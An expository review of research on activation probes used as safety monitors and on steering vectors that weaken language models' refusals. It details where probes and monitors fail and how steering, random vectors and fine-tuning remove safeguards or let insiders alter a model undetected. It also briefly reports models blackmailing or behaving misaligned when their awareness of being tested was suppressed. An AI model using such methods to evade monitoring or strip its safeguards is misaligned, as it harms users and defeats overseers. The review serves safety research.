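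A probe learns from the labels where the dataset's builders drew the line between toxic and rude. It may also learn how a dataset's wrong answers tend to be written, because it can use differences in length or style without any information about which answer is true. Training a simple classifier on word counts from the same texts would show how much of the 93.8% on HaluEval comes from such differences. If the classifier scored almost as well, the probe's result would be little evidence that Llama internally distinguishes true answers from false ones.

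ToxicChat-T5-Large, a text classifier built for ToxicChat and the only competitor trained on a test's own labels, beat every probe with an F1 of 0.772. The probes are still attractive because they come close without a second language model and add very little computation when Llama has already processed a message.

GPT-4o is also an old baseline, since OpenAI released it in 2024 and has replaced it several times. The judges had to answer with a single word or number, so they couldn't check a claim before ruling on it. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model would outperform a current model that reasons before answering.

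### Whose behaviour the probe detects

In these tests, the monitored model mostly reads text it did not write. Users wrote the messages in ToxicChat, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the statements in TruthGen. A probe that detects falsehoods in such text may not detect when the model is about to write one. To test this, experimenters would have to label the model's own answers and record its activations as it writes them.

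In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tried something more demanding still, which was to detect harmful text or a harmful action before the model produces it. They used three methods, each on a different model. The first used the direction between a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a fine-tuned one. The second applied probes to Llama 3.1 8B at the end of an unsafe opening they had written for the model's answer. The third used emotion vectors in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone.

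They report all three as negative results. The probes detected the situation in the prompt, or how the experimenters had built the contrast, rather than what the model was going to do. Such a monitor might raise an alert whenever blackmail was possible, even when the model was about to decline. It could still help decide which conversations to review more closely, but it couldn't replace checking the action itself.

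*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* reports a more favourable result. It trains probes on automatically generated multi-turn conversations to detect 18 indicators of misaligned behaviour. On test data that differed from the training data and covered five kinds of misbehaviour, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935, about as good as a strong language model acting as judge. They also raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations.

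Both results can be right, because signs of misbehaviour may be easy to detect once they appear in a model's reasoning, even if nothing in the earlier activations reliably predicts them. A probe that detects them during the reasoning may give an operator time to stop the action if the model plans before it acts, but not if it acts immediately.

### When the data change

Developers train a probe on the examples they have, then use it on conversations they haven't seen. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) measures how well probes work when those conversations differ from the training examples. An ordinary probe trained on competition math problems (MATH) had an AUROC of only 0.630 (guessing would give 0.5) when tested on the same model with school math word problems (GSM8K).

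The paper's alternative describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors, instead of by its raw numbers. This raised the AUROC to 0.753. It also helped whenever a probe trained on one set of trivia questions was tested on another, by as much as 0.131. The gains on trivia did not extend to transfer between BeaverTails and ToxicChat, two datasets on harmful content, where the averages were 0.779 with anchors and 0.783 without.

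Changing hardware settings does much less harm. Serving systems vary in how many requests they process at once and how precisely they round numbers, which slightly alters the activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained each of 768 probes under one configuration and tested it under the others. For probes that read the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

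Khatri also points out that accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of stability. If one verdict changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. In these experiments, accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. Individual verdicts would matter to someone whose message a monitor blocks on one server but not on another.

### Monitors in use

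Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle when inputs shift to long contexts or multi-turn conversations. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research digest, standard linear probes that average over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long contexts.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss harmful content in a long text. Suppose it gives each harmful token a score of 4 and each harmless token −1, and flags a text if the average is above zero. If 50 of a text's 100 tokens are harmful, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags the text. If the same 50 are among 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.975 and the probe misses them.

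Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch the attack, but a single odd token could then cause a false alarm, and longer texts are more likely to contain such a token. Google's researchers tried several compromises. The best one took a weighted average of the scores within a sliding window and kept the highest average.

Beaglehole and colleagues' detector reads only the last token, so it avoids averaging across tokens. It can detect a harmful passage thousands of tokens earlier only if the last token still carries information about that passage, and their benchmarks don't test whether it does.

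*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses probes that read a single block of Llama 3.3 70B, rather than combining blocks, to detect conversations in which a lot is at stake. The probes use the activations of every token. According to the accompanying post, *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they need about a millionth of the compute that the alternative does.

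The post also lists failures. The probes flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit", apparently because of the word "emergency". Jokes about serious subjects lowered the score, and so did harmless text around a serious passage. The scores were consistently lower than GPT-4o's ratings of the same conversations. An operator can correct for that by lowering the threshold, but changing the threshold would not stop the probes from reacting to the wrong words.

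Even a detector that does well on a benchmark can produce mostly false alarms in use, because harmful requests are much rarer in use than in the benchmark. The AgentHarm detector with an F1 of 0.850 flagged about 84% of harmful requests and 13% of harmless ones, by the reconstruction above. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, out of 100,000 requests it would flag 84 harmful ones and about 13,000 harmless ones. Users would not accept having every flagged request blocked.

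Such a detector is useful in a cascade, where the probe scores every conversation and a slower language model examines only the ones the probe flags. The language model in the example would read about 13% of the traffic. In the high-stakes post, a cascade outperformed both the probe and the language model used separately, which suggests that they make different mistakes. But a cascade that acts only on what the probe flags can't catch anything the probe misses, so the operator has to set the probe's threshold low and accept more false alarms.

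Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also combines probes with a classifier that reads the text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that in 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, no one found a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that defeats the system across many harmful requests. The result applies to the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

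## Demonstrations of weakened safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and steering can weaken this safeguard while the model runs. Beaglehole and colleagues demonstrated this with several kinds of output. Most of their evidence is examples rather than success rates.

### What the steered models produced

The table combines the first version of the paper with UC San Diego's announcement of the *Science* article.

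| Behaviour | What the steered models produced | How it was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | Instructions for harmful or illegal acts, including how to use cocaine | Examples |
| Giving out personal data | Social Security numbers, email addresses, social media links | Ten Social Security numbers checked, the rest examples |
| Inventing facts | A calculation of the percentage of forest fires that cause earthquakes | Examples |
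| Conspiracy thinking | Claims that the COVID vaccine was poisonous and that NASA was hiding a flat Earth | Examples |
| Political slant | Answers that favour one side | Examples |
| Combinations | Harmful or dishonest content in verse or Shakespearean English | Examples |

The two sources differ on how steering produced the harmful answers. In the first version, Beaglehole and colleagues steer towards harmfulness, while UC San Diego describes decreasing the importance of refusal. A vector for harmfulness might make a model add dangerous content to an innocent answer, whereas one that only reduces refusal should leave innocent answers unchanged. Steering the model with a given vector on a few hundred harmless requests would show which effect it has.

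Neither source gives the share of refused requests that models answered after steering. The closest figure is the 88% that Hsu and colleagues' contextual steering scored at getting Qwen2.5 7B to stop refusing, though that score is not entirely due to the concept vector.

A model steered past a refusal can still give a wrong answer. It could write fluent nonsense about chemistry, just as the model steered to write as a number theorist did about mathematics. To measure the danger, specialists would have to check whether the answers were correct and more useful than search engine results.

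The invented facts and conspiracy theories show a different weakness, since producing them didn't require bypassing a refusal. When asked whether forest fires cause earthquakes, the steered model answered that they do and supported the claim with pseudo-mathematics. An experimenter could measure how often steering causes such errors by asking several hundred questions that the unsteered model answers correctly and counting how many the steered model gets wrong.

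Political slant is harder to classify as a failure because chat models will usually argue for a party's position when a user asks them to. A partisan paragraph is a failure when the user asked a neutral question and doesn't know that someone has steered the model. Political answers also shifted when Siu and colleagues steered models away from inventing facts, so a shift doesn't prove that the vector represents politics.

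There is little evidence on how steering affects safeguards in vision-language models. In UC San Diego's one example, the model made a false claim about a harmless satellite image. It would be more worrying if steering also removed refusals that depend on the picture, such as a refusal to answer "How do I make this?" about a photograph of a weapon. An experimenter could test this by asking the same question about harmless and harmful pictures, then counting refusals with and without steering.

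### The Social Security numbers

Beaglehole and colleagues obtained ten consecutive Social Security numbers from a steered model and reported that third-party verification services found all ten valid. A year later, UC San Diego wrote that it was unclear whether the numbers were real or fabricated. Both statements can be true if "valid" means only that a number has the right format.

A Social Security number has nine digits. The first three can't be 000, 666 or anything from 900 to 999, the next two can't be 00, and the last four can't be 0000. That leaves

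$$898 \times 99 \times 9{,}999 \approx 889 \text{ million}$$

permitted numbers out of a billion. Nine random digits therefore pass a format check 89% of the time, and ten random numbers in a row all pass with probability $0.889^{10} \approx 0.31$. A model that has learned what these numbers usually look like would do better still. If the services checked only the format, ten out of ten is no evidence of memorised data.

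A stricter service might check whether a Social Security number has been issued. The US government has issued more than 450 million, about half of those permitted, so ten random permitted numbers would all pass only about once in a thousand attempts. Ten passes would be stronger evidence of memorisation, but still not proof. Until 2011 the first three digits depended on the state, and the government worked through the next two in a fixed order, so a model could improve its odds by imitating common patterns.

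A number that belongs to someone also reveals little unless the model links it to the right person. A cleaner test would use invented data. An experimenter could train a small model on text that pairs made-up names with made-up numbers, teach it to refuse to reveal the numbers, and then steer it. If the steered model matched names to their correct numbers far more often than chance allows, steering would have recovered memorised data.

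Beaglehole and colleagues also describe the email addresses and social media links as valid, without giving a count. The same doubt applies, since an address built from a common first name and surname often exists. Even if every number was invented, the examples show that the steered model produced text in the form of personal data when it should have refused.

### Refusal as a direction

Before the recursive feature machine was applied to language models, researchers knew that steering could switch off refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed this in 13 open-weight chat models in their 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found the direction without a nonlinear probe, by taking the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests,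 and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites 2025 research in which several directions jointly controlled safe behaviour, with one dominant. The number of directions may depend on how developers train the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training with more varied openings for refusals can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove a single vector. If so, a single refusal direction results partly from training a model to refuse in nearly the same words every time, which developers can change.

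The refusal direction also helps explain why steering towards an apparently unrelated concept can make a model less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines six models from three families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen 14B answered 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards "self-awareness". Adding a simple jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) raised this to 80%, which includes any effect the jailbreak would have had without steering.

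Across the six models, some vectors raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% and others lowered it by up to 50%. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* attributes the difference to how much each vector overlaps with the model's representation of refusal. Vectors that point partly away from this representation weaken the model's tendency to refuse, while those that point partly towards it have the opposite effect.

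This explanation suggests a repair. If $r$ is the refusal direction, with length one, the experimenter can remove the overlap from a steering vector $v$ before using it:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot r)\,r$$

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that an earlier attempt at this only partly restored safety. This can happen if, for example, the direction away from refusal is $(1, 0)$ but the log-odds that the model complies have the gradient $(1, 0.5)$. Adding the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ then raises the log-odds by about $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$. Removing the vector's overlap with the direction away from refusal leaves $(0, 0.8)$, which still raises them by about 0.4.

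The paper's own remedy is to optimise the direction to remove so that the remaining vector still steers the model without weakening its refusals. This requires neither reinforcement learning nor a second model. In the example, the search would ideally find $(1, 0.5)$, the direction that affects compliance, instead of $(1, 0)$.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) examines how steering affects a model's answer as the model writes it. The first few tokens largely determine whether the answer becomes a refusal, and steering for a harmless purpose can make the usual refusal openings less likely. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and goes on to comply in 1% of those answers and 90% of the others, for an overall compliance rate of about 2%. If steering lowers the share of refusal openings to 90%, compliance rises to about 10%.

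The paper also finds that steering affects more than the opening of a response. It moves the activations for harmful requests towards the region that harmless requests normally occupy, so the model is less likely to return to refusing later in the response. A defence that only forced the model to open with a refusal would therefore address only part of the problem.

### Random and unrelated directions

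A model might also stop refusing simply because steering disturbs it. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding random vectors to open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Without steering, the models refused all 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Random vectors raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

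That range appears in both the February 2026 revision of *The Rogue Scalpel* and the paper's listing at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. *Скальпель вместо молотка*, Kommersant's interview with Oleg Rogov, one of the researchers, from the Russian institute AIRI, gives an older range of 2 to 27%.

The largest test used 1,000 random directions on every request, producing 100,000 answers per model. Llama 3.1 8B complied in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 3.8%. The steering strength was moderate by one measure, since it lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by less than 1%. Llama complied with 13% of requests in the fraud category but only 0.1% of those about sexual content or economic harm.

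A language model judged the answers and counted incoherent or repetitive text as safe. When people checked 100 answers that it had judged harmful, they agreed with it on 94, so false alarms can't explain the result. But the unsteered models always chose the most probable next token, which gave one fixed answer per request. In some cases, refusal may have been only slightly more probable than compliance. Sampling many answers to each request from the unsteered models would show how often they comply.

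Korznikov and colleagues then replaced the random directions with 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features for Llama 3.1 8B. On a single request, the compliance rate was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with these features than with random vectors. Over all 100 requests, the paper's text gives a compliance rate of 4.6% for both, although a caption gives a range of 4.5 to 5.6%. The features that weakened refusal most had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". In one example, a feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also comply with a request it had refused.

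The strongest feature broke 35 of the 100 refusals, and 817 of the 1,000 features broke at least one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that screening for dangerous features is practically infeasible, because success on one category of request barely predicts success on another. Their own counts partly contradict this. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance on each request, independently of the others, the expected number of features that broke no refusal would be

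$$1{,}000 \times (1-0.046)^{100} \approx 9$$

In fact, 183 features broke none. The features must therefore differ considerably in how much they weaken refusal overall. Testing each feature on 100 requests would identify the worst ones, though it couldn't show that the rest are safe.

They also compared the 30 most harmful features with a known refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.027. They take this as evidence that the features don't work by pushing activations away from refusal. The low similarity rules out a large direct overlap, but it isn't conclusive, as the example with the gradient $(1, 0.5)$ shows. The vector $(0, 1)$ has no overlap with $(1, 0)$ and still makes compliance more likely, because later blocks also respond to the second entry.

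Both adding and subtracting each vector would help identify why refusal weakens. If adding a vector weakens refusal because of its direction, subtracting it should strengthen refusal. If both weaken refusal, general disturbance to the model is the more likely cause. Strengthening would be hard to see on requests the model already refuses every time, so the test should measure the probability of refusal rather than count answers.

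The results on overlap are compatible. The self-awareness vector raised compliance by 38 percentage points, far more than the few points that random directions typically add. Overlap with refusal could account for the large changes, while disturbance or indirect effects produce a smaller background increase.

### What is specific to gradient-derived vectors

One harmful answer from a steered model is poor evidence that the steering vector represents refusal or harmfulness, because random vectors can also break refusals. If a random vector has a 4.6% chance of breaking each refusal, and the chances are independent, someone who tries it on 20 requests has a 61% chance of at least one success. A high success rate on new requests would be much better evidence.

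Vectors that experimenters chose or trained to weaken refusals can produce high compliance rates. Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals with difference in means, and the best vector trained on a single example made the model comply with nearly all the requests in its test. Random vectors rarely achieve similar rates. None of these methods uses a probe's gradients, so the results don't show that the recursive feature machine is especially effective at weakening refusals.

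The 88% that Hsu and colleagues report doesn't establish such a claim either. In the same paper, trained sensing vectors made even random directions steer fairly well. We can't tell how much of the 88% depends on the concept vector without testing a random direction on the refusal task.

A random vector might break a refusal, but it is very unlikely to make a model bring up NASA conspiracies in answer after answer. The conspiracy-minded and political answers are therefore better evidence than broken refusals that a vector carries the intended concept, if they recur over many questions. Even then, a difference-in-means vector fitted to the same prompts and labels might work just as well.

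A fair comparison of the recursive feature machine, difference in means and random directions would use the same requests, the same blocks and shifts of the same length for all three, with a fixed coefficient chosen on separate requests. It would also measure the model's general ability, because a vector that breaks refusals by damaging the model is a different kind of threat from one that leaves it fully capable. Korznikov and colleagues didn't include gradient-derived vectors, so their results can't replace this comparison.

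The scores on the 512 concepts suggest that the recursive feature machine is at best modestly better than difference in means, which came close once the experimenters chose the tokens well.

### Steering against deception

The *Science* paper also describes using the method in the opposite direction, to steer models away from deceptive answers. In principle, this only requires changing the vector's sign, so anyone who has a vector for honesty can also reverse it.

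The evidence that steering can make models safer is weaker than the evidence that it can weaken their safeguards. The first version of the paper shows examples of steering towards dishonesty, and UC San Diego gives no success rate for steering away from it. One harmful answer is enough to prove that a refusal can fail, but a safeguard has to work nearly every time, so a single honest answer proves very little.

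Honesty is also difficult to measure. A false answer is a lie only if the model has the correct information, so the experimenter first has to establish what the model knows. The score then has to distinguish telling the truth more often from answering less often. Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 questions but answers only 60 truthfully and lies on the other 40. After steering, it lies on 10, answers 60 truthfully and declines to answer 30. The number of lies has fallen by three-quarters, but the number of true answers has not increased.

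*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It induces deception by threatening the model or giving it a role to play, then extracts vectors for deception. The vectors detected deception with 89% accuracy. The paper also reports that steering reliably induced or suppressed deception while preserving the models' core reasoning abilities. However, the 89% figure doesn't measure the share of lies that steering prevented, and the vectors didn't come from a recursive feature machine.

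*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test, built for Anthropic, that compares ways of making models honest across a range of settings in which they state things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty worked best. The prompts are an especially useful baseline because they take almost no effort and don't require access to activations. Testing the gradient-derived vectors in the same settings, and counting lies, true answers and refusals separately, would show whether the vectors add anything beyond prompting for honesty.

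## What the experiments say about deployed models

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so its risks for a deployed model depend on who runs the model. Users of a closed chat service can only send text. UC San Diego reports that Beaglehole and colleagues could not test closed commercial models such as Claude, though they expect the method to work on any open-source model.

Keeping a model closed doesn't make its activations harder to steer. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) mentions a test in which Anthropic steered Claude. The model gave almost no unsafe answers in standard safety tests, but it gave more when Anthropic used steering to suppress its awareness of being tested. With one vector, the rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8%.

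### Who could steer a model

A user who downloads Llama 3.1 8B can apply any vector at any strength, and no provider sees the requests or the answers. Extracting a vector takes little computing power, and free software handles much of the programming. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source IBM library for steering, prompting, changing the weights and changing how the model generates text. The harm such a user could do depends on the information the model can provide. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the same freedom with a more capable model.

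When a company steers an open-weight model and serves it to others, the people affected haven't chosen the steering. For example, a company could run a news assistant on Llama and steer it towards one political party. Users would see fluent answers and no sign of the vector. A hidden instruction in the prompt could have a similar effect, but users sometimes get models to repeat such instructions. They couldn't do this with a vector, because it contains no text.

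An outside tester could compare the assistant with the original model. If the original favoured the party in 50% of its answers and the assistant in 60%, the tester would need nearly 400 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Even then, the tester wouldn't know whether steering, fine-tuning or a hidden prompt had caused the difference.

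A provider might also offer steering as a feature, so that customers can strengthen or weaken a concept without access to the weights. The self-awareness vector in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* made Qwen 14B much more likely to answer harmful requests, so a customer who only wanted to change the model's personality could weaken its safeguards by accident. The provider still controls the system and can test each vector on harmful requests, limit its strength and check answers before sending them. Testing becomes much harder if customers can upload or combine vectors, because several small effects on refusal can add up.

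An insider at the company that runs a closed model may be able to steer it secretly. In Llama 3.1 8B, each activation has 4,096 entries, so the vectors for 31 blocks contain about 127,000 numbers and take up a quarter of a megabyte, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model. The insider wouldn't need to change the weights file, so comparing it with an approved copy wouldn't detect the steering. The operator would also have to check the code that runs the model and control who can change it.

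### Steering or fine-tuning

Anyone who has the weights could fine-tune the model instead of steering it. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, as computationally efficient but harder to use, because it needs training infrastructure and carefully chosen settings. Steering avoids much of this work. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method takes about 15 minutes to prepare, requires no training, and uses no more GPU memory than running the model. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes a steering update as a LoRA update restricted to a single direction, which explains why it needs so few parameters.

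Steering can also make better use of a small dataset. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares its steering method with LoRA on TruthfulQA, using Llama 3.1 8B. Steering did substantially better at every training set size. With more examples, LoRA steadily reduced the model's general ability, while the steered model's ability stayed close to the original's. The paper doesn't present this as an exhaustive comparison, and other fine-tuning settings might have done less damage.

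Steering's small data requirement is less of an advantage for weakening refusals, because fine-tuning also needs very little data. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that broke GPT-3.5's refusals by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples.

Fine-tuning may also be more effective. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. It considered only attacks that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Across 21 open-weight models, fine-tuning all the weights on harmful data gave an average score of 0.82, and LoRA gave 0.81. An attack on the model's internal representations at run time had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to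 8 billion parameters. This is only a rough guide to how well concept vectors would work, because the attack altered the embeddings.

Steering and LoRA are both reversible, since a user can keep a LoRA update in a separate file and remove it. Steering is easier to adjust while the model runs, an advantage that *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) emphasises. An operator could change the steering coefficient between answers, or steer only conversations that mention an election.

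An inspector can detect fine-tuning by comparing the model's weights with the original's. To find an added vector, they could give the running system and a clean copy the same text and compare their activations. Someone who sees only the answers can't make either comparison.

A model can also learn to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tunes a model to recognise vectors injected into its activations, and mixes ordinary instructions into the training data to preserve the model's other abilities. This might help an operator worried about insiders steering its model, but someone running a model privately can choose one without this training.

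Steering therefore offers little beyond convenience to someone who has the weights and only wants to remove refusals. It is more useful to an operator who wants a quick, adjustable change that leaves the weights file unchanged.

### How close the tested models are to current ones

Most of the steering experiments use Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, model families from 2024 that newer models have surpassed. UC San Diego also names DeepSeek among the models tested but gives no separate results for it. Hossain and colleagues tested the newer Qwen3 and found that fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of its 8-billion-parameter version about as much as those of Llama 3 8B.

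Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Mishra and colleagues left such models out of their experiments, partly because extracting steering vectors from them is more complicated. A vector that prevents an immediate refusal might still fail if the model's reasoning leads to a refusal. But steering also acts on every token of that reasoning, so it could have a larger effect. We can't tell which is more likely from results on models that answer immediately.

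Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The gap varies by subject, but the estimate suggests that within a few months of a closed model's release, people can download a comparably capable model and steer it themselves. If steering works as well on current open-weight models as it did on those from 2024, a steered model could now do more than the published demonstrations show.

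### Training models to withstand internal changes

Developers can train a model to refuse even when something disturbs its activations. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added random vectors at blocks where earlier tests had broken refusals. They trained each model for 20 steps to give its original answer despite these vectors, then blended the new weights with the old ones to protect its other abilities. The table shows how often random vectors produced unsafe answers, averaged over the most vulnerable block and its neighbours, and each model's accuracy on school maths problems.

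| Chat model | Unsafe answers, before | Unsafe answers, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 22% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 9% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 28% | 82% | 79% |

The improvement on Llama 3.1 8B is small, and both the training and the test used random vectors, whereas an attacker would choose a vector to break refusals. Mishra and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a version of Llama 3 8B trained with latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful disturbances instead of drawing them at random. Steering against refusal succeeded on 91% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 99% for the ordinary chat model.

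Those rates may be too high, because Mishra and colleagues judged answers by matching text strings instead of assessing their content. By the same measure, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 40% of the requests with no attack. Even so, the small difference between 91% and 99% suggests this training gave little protection against a well-chosen vector.

Other safeguards are meant to survive fine-tuning. The 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested included five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 without much loss of general ability. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but with a loss of accuracy that few developers would accept. The defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Failure to follow the required answer format accounted for 8 points of the drop,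 and wrong answers for the rest.

Some defences did better against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and harmful examples to 2% of the data, a tuned version of the Booster defence lowered the score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength fine-tuning, none of the tuned defences brought the score below 0.82. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful, so the better defences might still help a company that weakens its safeguards by accident.

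*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) proposes training models against the removal of a refusal direction. It reports that this reduces the success of both direction-removal and fine-tuning attacks, but that current safeguards still leave harmful knowledge in the model.

### Filtering and outside monitoring

Filtering the training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appear to withstand more fine-tuning aimed at hazardous biology than earlier work had tested. Filtering should also limit what steering can achieve, because a vector that switches off a refusal can't supply facts the model never learned.

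Filtering training data can't fix a model that people have already downloaded. It also works only when the danger comes from specialised knowledge, so it wouldn't prevent someone from steering a model toward a political slant or invented facts. Even when the danger does come from specialised knowledge, a user could paste the removed information into the prompt.

A provider can also use a separate classifier to check requests and answers. The classifier reads only the text, so it can catch a harmful answer whether the cause was a prompt, fine-tuning or steering. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ includes such a classifier, but its record against attacks doesn't show how well it would catch harmful answers from a steered model.

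Monitoring the steered model's own activations is riskier, because the added vector can change the probe's reading. *Steering Externalities* found that steering moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, which could make a probe miss the harmful requests. The provider could instead run the probe on an unsteered copy, but would then have to process each text twice. Neither kind of monitor protects against someone who downloads the model, because they can run it without a monitor.

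### What steerability implies about safety training

Researchers disagree about what it means that a vector can switch off refusals. Gu and colleagues conclude that current safety training is shallow. They argue that it teaches a model to refuse but changes its internal representations too little, so a small shift can bring the unwanted behaviour back. If they are right, a model that is easy to steer may also be vulnerable to a clever prompt. Davarmanesh and colleagues similarly present steering as a more direct way to find weaknesses in an open-source model than prompting.

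Mishra and colleagues object that steering provides little evidence about what users can do with text. Anyone who can edit a system's internal state can change its behaviour, so successful steering doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness that a prompt could exploit.

They support this with a proof that, under certain assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt could produce. Prompts of limited length can produce only a finite number of activations, with gaps between them. Adding a random vector almost always moves the activation into a gap, and the proof extends this to difference-in-means vectors. Someone could choose a vector that makes the activation at one token exactly match another prompt's activation, but the activations at the next token would almost surely differ. The proof doesn't cover vectors from a recursive feature machine, though the same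 reasoning suggests a similar result.

The proof rules out prompts that produce exactly the same activations as steering, but a prompt might still produce the same behaviour. Suppose an activation were a single number, prompts could produce only whole numbers, and the model complied whenever the number was above 10. Steering could move the activation from 3 to 11.5, which no prompt can produce, but a prompt that produced 12 would make the model comply too. Steering from 3 to 3.001 would also give a number no prompt can produce, but it wouldn't change the model's answer. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come to steered activations, and their proof doesn't cover the effects of storing a model's numbers at lower precision.

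Their experiments give some evidence about this distance, but they cover only three models, each with about a billion parameters or fewer, and 10 test requests for each kind of steering. In most cases, a search for the text whose activations came closest to the steered ones recovered the original request, which produced the usual unsteered answer.

When long prompts got Llama 3.2 1B to comply with harmful requests, its activations moved further from the steered ones. The prompts and the steering seem to have worked in different ways, so a successful steering vector may not reliably predict which prompts will succeed. But the experiment shows that prompts can sometimes overcome the same refusals that steering does.

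A model can resist one text attack and still be easy to steer. A simple text attack succeeded on 93% of requests to the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model and on none to the version with latent adversarial training, but steering still broke that version 91% of the time. Other text attacks might also work on it.

Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover that knowledge with five text attacks and six attacks that altered the model's activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%.

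| Method of removing knowledge | Before attacks | Best text attack | Best internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With representation rerouting, text attacks recovered almost nothing, while the best internal attack recovered nearly everything. Random disturbance couldn't raise the score from 26% to 66%. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and it used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, probably too few to teach the subject again. So most of the knowledge must have remained in the model, as we would expect if safety training is shallow. But the text attacks couldn't recover it, which supports Mishra and colleagues' objection. TAR resisted both kinds of attack, but impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

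Che and colleagues also compared attacks on 65 models from which knowledge had been removed. Text attacks tended to work well on the same models where disturbing the activations did. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the strongest text attack on 64 of the 65 models. When four attacks were used to predict how well the strongest text attack would succeed, including internal attacks (those that alter activations or weights) raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Internal attacks can therefore help a developer make a cautious estimate of how badly a model might fail.

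This is still limited evidence about steering. All 65 models came from Llama 3 8B, and 64 were successive versions from only eight methods, so they weren't independent tests. The correlations were weaker with a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Two internal attacks, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text, still showed a clear relationship, but neither closely resembles steering.

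Che and colleagues tested nine chat models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between internal attacks and ordinary text attacks, but internal attacks correlated well with one private attack that used several messages. With only nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

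A larger experiment could help settle the disagreement. For each model, researchers could find the smallest shift, relative to the usual length of its activations, that makes it comply with half the requests it would otherwise refuse. They could also measure how often text attacks succeed within a fixed number of attempts. With about 30 independently trained models, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between steerability and attack success. If easily steered models were more vulnerable to text attacks, even after adjusting for general ability, steerability would be a useful warning about chat services. If not, it would matter mainly to people who can alter the activations.

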